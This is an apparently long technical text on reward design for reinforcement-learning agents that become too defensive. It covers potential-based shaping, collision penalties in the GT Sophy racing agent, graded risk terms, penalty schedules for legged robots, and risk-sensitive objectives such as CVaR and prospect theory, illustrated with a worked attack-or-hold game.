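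Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a potential can help or hurt learning. They used a standard task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal on the right. One potential favoured positions further to the right, a flawed guide because the car has to start by going left. Another favoured height. The table shows the average ordinary reward over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes each.

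| Potential | First fifth of the run | Last fifth of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | −785 | −185 |
| Further right | −379 | −290 |
| Higher up | −594 | −182 |
| Vote between the two | −331 | −180 |

The flawed potential more than halved the early losses, but after 100 episodes the policy trained with it was much worse than the one trained without shaping. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but training may end before the agent learns that policy. In the last row, the two shaped policies each ranked the possible actions, and the car took the action with the highest combined rank. This method worked best overall.

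The car in this experiment moved at random during training, so the shaping could not guide its exploration. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the extra rewards helped by spreading information about the goal through the value estimates more quickly. Shaping could have a larger effect on an agent that chooses its own actions, whether helpful or harmful, depending on the quality of the potential.

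### Shaping with several learners

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so shaping should instead preserve the game's *Nash equilibria*, the sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does this, even if each agent has its own potential. They also showed that no other form of shaping guarantees it in every game.

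The final potentials have to be zero here too. Grześ illustrates this with a short game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which ends with a reward of 9, and a risky branch. On the risky branch, the reward is 10 if the two agents' next actions match and −10 if they don't. The game has equilibria that lead to rewards of 10 and 9. If the designers give the −10 outcome a large potential and don't reset it to zero at the end, heading for that outcome also becomes an equilibrium.

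Even when shaping preserves the equilibria, it can affect which one the agents reach. While the second agent still acts at random, the risky branch is worth 0 on average, so the first agent may settle for the safe reward of 9 and never discover the reward of 10. A potential on the risky branch could keep the first agent trying it until the two have learned to coordinate, while a potential on the safe branch could lead the first agent to give up on the risky one sooner.

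This matters in self-play with a heavy failure penalty. When one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as at L = 1, all equilibria give a player the same average payoff. When L is above 1, a game may have a passive equilibrium and a more active one with different payoffs, and shaping may lead the agents to either. But if passive play by both players is an equilibrium under the training reward, it remains one whatever potential is used.

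### A learner that collapsed into safety

Potential-based shaping can also occur alongside the problem it is meant to solve. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents to earn rewards in small simulated worlds while obeying safety rules. Their method is a safety filter, or *shield*, that takes replacement actions from a separately trained backup policy. They compared it with several other methods, including an unshielded Q-learner that received a fixed penalty for breaking the rules.

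They tested shaping in one of these worlds, a 15-by-15 grid where the agent earns 1 for each coloured square it reaches and random moves sometimes replace the ones it chooses. A tracker with 22 states records how close the agent is to breaking the rule. (The paper calls this rule Property 2, but its own description of the grid gives 22 states to Property 3, which requires the agent to reach a certain kind of square within ten steps of entering another kind.)

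Goodall and Belardinelli tried two versions of a potential-based term added to the safety cost. In the first, the potential rose as the tracker got closer to a violation, so a step toward a violation raised the cost. With this potential, the penalty-based learner collapsed to the safest possible policy and earned no reward. It had earned about 22 per episode under either rule in the main experiments, which used no shaping. The second potential measured how many steps the tracker needed to return to its initial state, and improved both safety and reward.

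The shielded learner was less sensitive. The first potential slightly destabilized its training and left it with a suboptimal policy, while the second made training more stable and led to the best policy.

Goodall and Belardinelli see the collapse as a sign of how hard penalty-based methods are to tune, since small changes in the penalty can upset the balance between safety and the task. If the terms cancelled properly, the theorem implies that the best policy was unchanged and the learner failed to find it. That could easily happen with the penalty multiplier of 10 used in this grid. If a step toward a violation raised the potential by 0.3, for example, the agent would immediately lose 3, compared with a reward of 1 for a coloured square. It would get the 3 back only after complying with the rule, so an agent that gave up too soon would never learn that the loss was recoverable.

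The terms may also have failed to cancel, because episodes stop after 250 steps, when the tracker may be in a state with a nonzero potential. The test doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one grid and one rule. But it shows that a designer can't rule out shaping as a cause of avoidance just because the extra reward has the right form.

### Choosing the potential

Ng and colleagues suggested using a state's value under the best policy as its potential. Lu and colleagues show that this works well because the agent then only has to compare immediate rewards. The best action in each state earns 0 on average, and any worse action earns less.

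At the front line with L = 4, this ideal potential is 0.5 if an attack succeeds 90% of the time. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the agent should hold, so the ideal potential is 0. The potential of 0.5 in the worked example was therefore too high, and the agent would have gone to the front line for no benefit until it learned not to. The ideal potential also depends on L, so a designer who changes the penalty should revise the potential.

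Designers rarely know these values in advance, so recent work tries to estimate them automatically. *APF+* (2025) lets a game-playing agent learn its potential from the information it collects in training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets both images and text, and keeps improving the potential throughout training. The guarantee still holds when the potential changes, as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived. Learning the potential from experience poses a particular problem for defensive agents, though. If the agent has mostly failed so far, the states just before an attempt may get low potentials, which discourages further attempts.

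Estimates can be useful without any guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a system to write mathematical proofs that the Lean software can check. An ideal potential would rise with each valid step and fall sharply at the first error, so the system would learn where a proof went wrong. The true values are unknown, so the paper uses this potential only as a model of a good learning signal.

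Which states' potentials matter most depends on the algorithm. R-max learns a model of its environment and explores by assuming that unfamiliar states are as good as possible. Grześ shows that the potentials of familiar states have no effect on this exploration. The designer should give promising unfamiliar states potentials of zero or more to steer the agent toward them while keeping its exploration optimistic.

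*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers proposed a general method in 2015 for turning any helpful bonus into one that leaves the best policy unchanged, but that others showed in 2022 that the method can still change it. The 2022 work proposed shrinking the bonus to zero during training. An agent could then get practice that it would otherwise have avoided. But if its chance of success is still 0.6 when the bonus reaches zero, and L is still 4, the best policy is again to hold.

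## Changing what is penalised, and when

Potential-based shaping can't help when the best policy for the training reward is itself too defensive. The designer then has to change the reward. Besides lowering L, they can penalise different failures, start the penalty before a failure happens, or penalise holding. If the reward is sound but the agent never learned the task, the designer can instead delay the full penalty until the agent has some skill.

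### Penalizing fault in a racing game

Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, became too cautious because it lost reward for other drivers' mistakes. It plays Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game in which human stewards penalise drivers who cause collisions. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early tests against expert players, when the training reward penalised every collision, whoever was at fault. The agent sometimes braked near other cars or gave way as they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

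In the attack-or-hold game, for example, suppose L is 4, but the agent is to blame for only half of its failed attacks and the designers don't want to penalise the other half. The intended reward then subtracts 2 per failure on average, the break-even probability is 0.67, and the agent should attack in three situations. If the training reward subtracts 4 for every failure, the agent attacks in only two.

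Not penalising an agent for failures that aren't its fault makes sense in a racing game, where stewards decide what is penalised. On a public road, a collision can injure people regardless of who caused it, so it is reasonable for a car to keep its distance from bad drivers.

Fault is also hard to measure. The game detected when two cars touched, but not who was to blame. The team had too few labelled collisions to train a program to judge fault, so it wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. The agents found loopholes in every version. Just over a week before their first races against top players, in July 2021, they were ramming opponents out of the way in tests, and the test drivers warned that stewards would disqualify them.

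Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, give the penalties that replaced these rules:

- a fixed penalty for any collision, whoever caused it
- a penalty for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed
- on the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, a further penalty for hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or for colliding in a curve, unless an opponent had run into the agent from behind

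On that circuit, the researchers had first tried raising only the penalty for any collision, which made the agent very timid.

Keeping a small penalty for every collision limits the damage from a loophole. In the attack-or-hold game, suppose every failure carries a penalty of 1, plus 3 more if the agent is at fault. If the agent is at fault in half of its failures, the average penalty is 2.5, and it still attacks in the three situations where it should. If it then finds a kind of attack whose failures never count as its fault, it needs a 0.5 probability of success to break even on that attack. If only fault were penalised, the break-even probability would be 0, and the agent would make such attacks however unlikely they were to succeed.

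In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy lost to a team of four leading players by 86 points to 70. The agents had two collision infractions and a warning, and the humans had one infraction. In October the agents won the rematch by 104 points to 52. They received two penalties for excessive contact on the Sarthe circuit, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

These results show that an agent trained with the combined penalty can race competitively, but not that the penalty caused the win. The team had already switched to this kind of penalty before the July defeat. Between the two events it improved the training, enlarged the neural network, made small changes to the rewards and chose better practice opponents. Wurman and colleagues provide more informative evidence about the penalties in a separate test, where they removed parts of the collision penalty. The agents became notably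 more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

According to Sony AI, the penalty for any collision no longer made the agent avoid other cars because the agent had become better at driving close to them and had better opponents to practise against. The team tested the effect of opponents by training five agents against each of three groups. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced GT Sophy. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned to stay away from other cars and weren't competitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results.

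Staying away made sense against the aggressive opponents and was too defensive only against better drivers. If an agent is too timid, its designer should therefore check which opponents it trained against before changing the penalty.

### Penalizing danger before a failure

A penalty that arrives only after a crash does little to help the agent work out which earlier action was dangerous. A graded risk term subtracts a little reward as danger rises, so the agent also learns from near misses.

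Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, added such a term to the reward of a simulated car crossing intersections without traffic lights. One part depends on the distance to other vehicles and obstacles. In one dimension, with g as the gap between two vehicles and r as the desired gap, their formula and settings for two cars driving in the same direction give a penalty of

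$$\left[1 + \left(\frac{g}{r}\right)^4\right]^{-4}$$

before weighting. The penalty is 1 when the vehicles touch, about 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap.

The other part also takes speed into account. When one car follows another, the desired gap is the distance the follower would need if the leader braked as hard as possible while the follower accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently. With the paper's settings, that gap is about 4.7 metres when both cars are travelling at 4 metres per second. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time left before a collision.

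The researchers compared this reward with two simpler ones. The first covered traffic rules and progress, and the second added driving style and comfort. The table compares the second with the complete reward on intersections that were not part of training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Risk term | Success | Collision | Left the road | Average share of route completed |
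|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 79% |
| 0.75 | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 71% |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 52% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 63% |

The paper reports 21% fewer collisions on average, which matches the average fall in percentage points in this table. Relative to the collision rate without the risk term, the fall is about 42%. Cars trained with the simplest reward made less progress, completing between 43% and 57% of the route, and their collision rates ranged from 42.5% to 61.9%.

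With the risk term, the cars completed more of the route, and almost none ran out of time under any of the rewards, so they didn't become safer by refusing to cross. But they left the road far more often. In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 23.9 percentage points while successes rose by only 12.1, mostly because more cars left the road. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, which is hard to accept without knowing what a car would hit beside the road. The experiment also doesn't show that a risk term can correct avoidance, because the cars weren't over-defensive to begin with.

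Adding a risk term to a failure penalty that already reflects the full harm can cause avoidance. In the attack-or-hold game with L = 4, suppose every attack, successful or not, also carries a penalty of 2(1 − p), twice its chance of failing. On average, this has the same effect as raising L to 6. The break-even probability rises to 0.86, and the agent attacks in one situation instead of two. To keep the best policy unchanged, the designer has to lower the failure penalty to 2. The agent then loses the same amount on average as before, but it learns something about the danger from every attack.

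That calculation assumes the designers know the true risk. A term based on distance alone would also penalise a skilled racing driver for overtaking closely but safely.

### Charging for stalling

A designer can also make holding less attractive. With a charge of c for each draw, the general break-even formula becomes

$$p > \frac{L-c}{1+L}$$

The charge that moves the break-even probability to a chosen value p* is therefore L − p*(1 + L). The table shows the best policies for several charges at a training penalty of 4. The last two columns leave out the charge, on the assumption that holding does no real harm.

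| Charge for holding | Break-even probability | Situations attacked | Episodes lost | Intended reward, true L = 1 | Intended reward, true L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2 of 10 | 2% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 3 of 10 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.075 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 12.5% | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 7 of 10 | 24.5% | 0.21 | −0.525 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0 | −1.5 |

If the true L is 1, a charge of 1.5 exactly corrects the inflated training penalty. A larger charge makes the agent reckless. With a charge of 4, it attacks even when its chance of success is 0.05. If the true L is 4 and holding is harmless, any charge large enough to change the policy makes it worse.

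Holding sometimes does real harm. If a missed trip does half as much harm as a finished trip does good, the penalty of 0.5 belongs in the intended reward too, and 0.7 is the correct break-even probability. It is therefore better to set the penalty by asking how much harm a draw does than by raising it until the agent attacks.

In longer tasks, penalising every time step also discourages necessary waiting, such as giving way at an intersection. To avoid this, Abouelazm and colleagues apply no penalty when an episode runs out of time.

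A narrower penalty can avoid the problem. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a legged robot that earned its main reward for being at a target at the end of an episode. The robot incurred penalties during the episode, and larger ones while walking. Because discounting made later penalties smaller, it learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target, so the robot could still arrive early and wait at the target without incurring it.

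*Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer's informal account, describes an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2 that stalled to protect its health points, so some fights lasted more than 40 turns. After the developer added a penalty of 0.01 per turn and changed other parts of the reward, fights took 4 to 8 turns.

Rewarding progress against an opponent is another way to discourage passive play. GT Sophy at first earned reward only for moving along the track, so it could follow a fast car and earn plenty of reward without risking a collision by overtaking. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it, so that the agent could not earn extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing again.

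### Raising the penalty gradually

Several teams training walking robots have seen a simple form of avoidance. They reward movement but penalise effort, jerky motion and hard footfalls, so a robot that can't walk yet incurs these penalties while earning little reward.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, report that a four-legged robot trained with all its penalties from the start learned to stay in place. (The paper's supplement instead says that it learned to fall, which would make sense if a fall ended the episode and stopped the penalties.) To prevent this, they multiplied most of the penalties by a factor k that started at 0.03 and grew after each round of training by the rule

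$$k_{t+1} = k_t^{0.997}$$

Under this rule, k reaches about 0.46 after 500 rounds, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 1,500. The robot trained for 15,000 rounds, so it faced nearly the full penalties for about nine-tenths of training.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its robot could ignore the reward for following a commanded speed and satisfy several penalty terms at once by standing still. The researchers avoided this by slowly raising the penalty multiplier from 0 to 1. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used a similar linear increase for a large collection of simulated robots and found that training became less sensitive to the exact size of each penalty.

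The beginner that needed about 3,500 episodes to break even at L = 4 shows why a schedule can work. With L at 0, even its first attacks, which succeed 30% of the time, are worth 0.3 on average. It therefore attacks more often and reaches the same skill in a little over 80 episodes. If the designers raise L to 4 only once its chance of success is 0.9, it still has reason to attack.

By the formula for setting the penalty, an attack is worth making only while L is below p/(1 − p), which starts at about 0.43 for this learner. A penalty schedule that rises faster than this limit can bring the avoidance back. A schedule based on elapsed time can't adjust for a slow learner, so it is safer to tie the penalty to measured success.

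*GeCCo* (2025), which trained a legged robot to place its feet on chosen targets, comes close to this. The scale of some penalties starts at 0 and rises with the difficulty level. The level goes up when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and down when it completes fewer than 5.

The formula also implies that raising L gradually doesn't change the final policy if practice doesn't improve the agent's chance of success. In the original attack-or-hold game, for example, an agent with a success chance of 0.65 attacks until L passes about 1.86 and then stops. Once L reaches 4, it has the same policy as an agent trained at 4 throughout. That policy is right if the true L is 4, but too defensive if the true L is 1, in which case the schedule has only delayed the problem. The same is true of a learner whose skill levels off below the break-even probability.

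### Testing a two-stage schedule

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, compared a schedule directly with training on the full reward from the start. They combined a task reward and a behaviour reward, which covered such things as jerk and effort, using a weight w:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

The agent first trained with w at 0. Once its task reward had stopped improving and was at least 1.5 times that of a random policy, the algorithm raised w to its final value. It stored the two rewards separately so that it could recalculate the reward for old attempts and keep learning from them. The researchers found this reuse critical for stable training.

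The average success rate on four simulated robot-arm tasks rose from 62.1% to 97.6% with a final weight of 0.25. The success rate for a mobile robot that had to reach a goal rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three final weights. Each setting used only three random seeds, but the gain on the robot-arm tasks is large.

When the researchers raised the final weight on those tasks, agents trained with the schedule succeeded less often, though still more often than agents trained without one. The formula for L predicts this drop when the final penalties outweigh the task reward. The later stage of training may also have damaged a skill that was still worth using, and the success rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

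The penalties in these robot studies mostly concern how a robot moves. A failure penalty is different because an agent first trained without it may learn reckless ways to win that it later has to unlearn. This early stage also produces many failures, so it should be run in a simulator if failures do real damage.

Changing the reward during training has other risks. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an abrupt change can leave the agent's value estimates out of date, and that a badly managed schedule can produce a policy suited to an intermediate reward. It recommends measuring performance on the final task throughout training. For a defensive agent, these measurements should include the engagement rate, since a sudden drop as L rises shows the value of L at which the agent stops engaging.

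### Starting from a policy that can already succeed

A designer can also start with a competent policy, copied from recordings or trained on an easier version of the task, and apply the full penalty at once. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, then from the first episode attacks at L = 4 gain more reward than they lose on average, and the average update makes them more common. In the button-press experiment, recorded successes helped the robot arm learn despite a heavy collision penalty.

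A warm start of this kind suits tasks in which early failures bring large losses, if someone can supply the recordings. It has the same limit as a schedule. If the copied policy succeeds only 70% of the time, an attack at L = 4 is worth −0.5, and further training will teach the agent to stop attacking. Designers can also phase in risk aversion, for much the same reason that they phase in a penalty.

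### Matching the change to the cause

| Diagnosed cause | Change | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The training penalty exceeds the true harm | Lower L | More failures than the intended reward justifies |
| The agent loses reward for failures that don't count against it | Penalize fault more, and keep a small penalty for every failure | Loopholes in the rules for fault |
| The failure penalty comes too late to show which actions are dangerous | Add a graded risk term and lower the failure penalty to match | Counting the same harm twice |
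| The agent stalls although waiting does harm | Charge for the harm that waiting does | Reckless attempts, or deliberate failure to end the episode |
| The agent stopped trying before it became skilled | Raise the penalty gradually, or start from a competent policy | A collapse when the full penalty applies |
| Holding is best under the intended reward | Leave the reward alone | Pressure to make the agent look bolder |

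## Choosing a risk-sensitive objective

Even when the failure penalty is right, designers may want an agent to avoid bad episodes more than it would if it were trained to maximize average return. They can train it on a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution of returns into one number. Some risk measures can also make an agent take more risks, so researchers have tried them on agents that get stuck on safe but mediocre play.

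The best attack in the attack-or-hold game succeeds with probability 0.95. At L = 4, it earns 0.75 on average, while holding earns 0, so a risk-neutral agent attacks.

### Four ways to value the same gamble

Exponential utility puts each return through an exponential function before averaging. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, give the value of a return G as

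$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right]$$

As β approaches 0, this objective becomes the average return. A large positive β moves it toward the best possible return, and a large negative β moves it toward the worst. When β is negative, its absolute value is the agent's *risk parameter*. At a risk parameter of 1, a win in the gamble counts as $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and a loss as $e^{4}$, or 54.6. Their weighted average is 3.08, so the attack is worth −log 3.08 = −1.12 and the agent holds. At a risk parameter of 0.5, the attack is worth 0.11 and the agent attacks.

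This measure uses the whole distribution, but it depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a risk-neutral agent does, but for an agent with a risk parameter of 0.5, it has the same effect as raising the parameter to 1, so the agent stops attacking. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that only the two extremes of this measure, the average and the worst case, scale with the rewards.

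A second approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - k\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

A larger k makes the agent more cautious, and a negative k would make it seek risk. The variance of the gamble is 1.1875, so the agent refuses to attack once k is above about 0.63. This objective has a flaw: it penalizes outcomes above the mean as much as those below it. A free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing can't lose, but its variance is 9, so at k = 0.5 it is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 and the agent turns it down. The same agent would accept the gamble, which can lose 4. The objective is also hard to optimize in longer tasks. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that finding the best policy for it is NP-hard even when the designers know exactly how the environment works,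 so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

For CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of episodes, Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

Here $\mathrm{VaR}_u$, the value at risk, is the return that separates the worst fraction u of episodes from the rest. The worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes are all losses. At any α above 0.05, the worst fraction α also includes some wins, and the formula gives 1 − 0.25/α. The attack is worth −1.5 at α = 0.1, 0 at α = 0.25 and 0.5 at α = 0.5. The agent has no reason to attack at any α up to 0.25.

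CVaR depends only on the worst fraction α of returns, so at α = 0.05 the attack is worth −4 even if the reward for winning is a million. Raising α to 1 gives the average return, so CVaR can make an agent cautious or risk-neutral but never risk-seeking. Designers should check how a paper defines α. In finance, α = 0.9 often refers to the worst tenth of returns, as it does in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026).

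CVaR weights all episodes in the tail equally and ignores the rest. Other measures spread the weight more gradually, and Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that CVaR can be used to build a family of them. For example, a measure that gives 70% weight to the average and 30% to CVaR at α = 0.1 gives the gamble a value of 0.525 − 0.45 = 0.075, so the agent attacks but still takes the tail into account.

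Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe human choices, changes the probabilities and also treats gains and losses separately. Prashanth and colleagues define the value of an outcome X as

$$\int_0^\infty w^+\bigl(P(u^+(X)>z)\bigr)\,dz - \int_0^\infty w^-\bigl(P(u^-(X)>z)\bigr)\,dz$$

The functions $u^+$ and $u^-$ say how much a gain or a loss of a given size matters, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ distort the probabilities. For the gamble, the formula reduces to $w^+(0.95)\,u^+(1) - w^-(0.05)\,u^-(-4)$. Tversky and Kahneman recommend the weight function

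$$w(p) = \frac{p^\eta}{\bigl(p^\eta + (1-p)^\eta\bigr)^{1/\eta}}$$

with η between 0 and 1. Smaller values of η exaggerate small probabilities more. At η = 0.7, a 5% chance of losing counts as about 11% and a 95% chance of winning as about 86%. If gains and losses count at face value, the attack is worth 0.42. If losses count double, as a simple form of loss aversion, it is worth −0.02 and the agent holds.

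| Measure | Setting | Value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | – | 0.75 | Attack |
| Exponential utility | Risk parameter 0.5 | 0.11 | Attack |
| Exponential utility | Risk parameter 1 | −1.12 | Hold |
| Mean minus k × variance | k = 0.5 | 0.16 | Attack |
| Mean minus k × variance | k = 1 | −0.44 | Hold |
| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 0.5 | Attack |
| CVaR | α = 0.1 | −1.5 | Hold |
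| Prospect theory | η = 0.7 | 0.42 | Attack |
| Prospect theory | η = 0.7, losses doubled | −0.02 | Hold |

Prospect theory makes the most sense when designers want to maximize people's satisfaction. Prashanth and colleagues apply it to traffic lights, where drivers judge their own delays. The theory also reproduces a human habit that designers may not want. People tend to prefer a certain gain of $500 to an even chance of $1,000, but they prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. An agent trained with this objective may likewise gamble to avoid a certain loss, even if it avoids risk when choosing between gains.

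There are practical drawbacks too. The best policy may have to choose at random between actions, so an engagement rate between 0 and 100% in a single situation doesn't necessarily mean the agent was poorly trained. Estimating the value also takes more data. By the paper's bounds, halving the error takes four times as many episodes with a smooth weight function, but about seven times as many with the one above at η = 0.7.

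### Counting the same loss twice

A risk-averse objective on top of an inflated penalty counts the same loss twice. In a game with a single choice, this is easy to measure, because each risk-averse objective makes the same choices as a risk-neutral one with a larger penalty. For CVaR, the equivalent penalty is

$$L_{\text{equivalent}} = \frac{1+L}{\alpha} - 1$$

The table gives the equivalent penalty and the number of situations in which the agent attacks, assuming that it judges each situation separately.

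| Objective | Equivalent penalty at L = 1 | Attacks in | Equivalent penalty at L = 4 | Attacks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1 | 5 of 10 | 4 | 2 of 10 |
| Exponential utility, risk parameter 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 of 10 | 16.2 | 1 of 10 |
| Exponential utility, risk parameter 1 | 2.7 | 3 of 10 | 84.8 | none |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.4 | 3 of 10 | 15.8 | 1 of 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 4 | 2 of 10 | 11.5 | 1 of 10 |
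| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 9 | 1 of 10 | 24 | none |

Suppose a failure cancels four successes, so the true L is 4. Training a risk-neutral agent with L = 4 gives the same best policy as setting L to 1 and using CVaR with α = 0.4. If designers combine L = 4 with this CVaR objective, they count the asymmetry twice, and the agent behaves as if a failure cancelled 11.5 successes. The overcounting grows fastest with exponential utility, because the penalty is in the exponent. At a risk parameter of 1, raising L from 1 to 4 multiplies the equivalent risk-neutral penalty by about 31.

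The double counting can be hard to notice if L was set by asking how likely success would have to be before a sensible person would make the attempt, because the answer may already include that person's dislike of risk. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a game with very low stakes. The CVaR model described about 40% of them better than a model based on averages did, and many of those people behaved as if α were below 0.2.

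A risk-averse objective is still reasonable when the harm from failures doesn't simply add up. A company that can survive one expensive accident a year but not three in a month has good reason to consider more than the average. If failures across a large fleet cause separate harms that add up, the average return with the correct L is the right objective, and extra risk aversion makes the agent too defensive. Designers who are unsure can calculate the equivalent penalty for a simple attempt and ask whether they would have accepted it as L.

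CVaR can cause a worse problem when it takes the worst fraction of episodes from all ten situations together. According to Luo and Delage, a common way of training on CVaR is to collect a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst ones. At L = 4, an agent that attacks in the best two situations loses 2% of episodes, holds in 80% and wins 18%. Its worst tenth contains the losses and some draws and averages −0.8, while its worst half averages −0.16. An agent that always holds gets 0 on both. Wins enter the average only when the worst fraction, α, is above 0.82, and they outweigh the losses only when α is above 0.9.

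The best policy for this pooled objective therefore never attacks at any α below 0.9 when L = 4, and even when L = 1 it never attacks at any α below 0.75. A designer should be wary of a pooled CVaR whenever holding guarantees 0. One remedy is to calculate CVaR separately for each starting situation and average the results. Exponential utility doesn't have this problem, because each situation contributes a separate term to the average inside the logarithm.

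Designers who worry more about flaws in their simulator than about bad luck can instead apply a risk measure to their uncertainty about the environment. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) takes this approach. For example, suppose designers think the best attack succeeds with probability 0.99 or 0.91 and consider both equally likely. Its average return at L = 4 is 0.95 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so the agent should attack even if the designers assume the worse case. An agent maximizing CVaR over individual episodes at α = 0.2 would refuse to attack, because even a very good attack sometimes fails.

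### Whether a changed reward could do the same work

In the attack-or-hold game, designers could add the equivalent penalties to the reward instead of using risk measures. In longer tasks, adjusting the reward may not be enough, because the agent's best action may depend on how much reward it has already collected.

Suppose the agent plays the game twice in each episode at L = 4, and the designers care only about how far the total falls below 0. If the agent wins the first round, it should hold in the second, because a failed attack would take its total to −3. If it loses the first round, its total is −4, and it should attack whenever the chance of success is above 0.8. In the situation with a 0.95 chance of success, it should therefore hold after a win and attack after a loss. A reward that depends only on the situation and the action can't favour both choices.

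Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider two rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action, and compare the returns they give to every endless sequence of states and actions. If both returns rank all the sequences in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The only changes that keep the order are therefore changes of scale and zero point, which don't affect an agent's attitude to risk. No such reward can reproduce exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic utility of the original return. (The paper prints exponential utility with the wrong sign in the exponent, but its result covers both signs.)

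The result has several conditions:

- It covers every conceivable sequence, including many that can't occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that if the environment branches like a tree and all rewards stop at the ends of the branches, designers can transform the return however they like. The one-choice game has this form, which is why a larger L can imitate a risk measure there. But the designers need to know the environment in detail, and the new reward may not work in another one.
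- It requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. If designers only want one particular policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward achieves this. Skalse and Abate reply that training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.
- It may not need the condition on the discount factor. Skalse and Abate don't know whether their result holds below 0.5, but designers rarely use such a low value.

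The theorem doesn't apply directly to CVaR, which isn't a utility of single returns. Designers can turn it into one, though, if they let the agent's state include the reward collected so far. Luo and Delage describe the method, which starts from another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \left\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(y - G,\, 0)\bigr] \right\}$$

For a fixed threshold y, only one part of the objective depends on the policy, the average shortfall below y, so the agent can learn with an ordinary risk-neutral method. Its state includes a running total k of the original discounted rewards. During training, it receives no reward until the end, when it receives a penalty equal to the amount by which k falls short of y. The designers repeat this for different thresholds and keep the best result.

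The search over thresholds is essential, as the gamble shows at α = 0.1:

| Threshold y | Value of attacking | Value of holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −9 |

Holding has the best value in the table, 0, and is the correct choice under CVaR. If designers fixed the threshold at 1, the agent would treat a draw as a shortfall and attack, so a poor threshold can make an agent that is meant to be risk-averse take risks.

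This method is consistent with Skalse and Abate because it changes what counts as a state. In many games the change is small, since the agent already observes the score, as in Mohan's tennis simulator. The method's main drawback is that the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, which makes learning harder. Many CVaR methods therefore leave out the running total and accept a policy that may not be the best.

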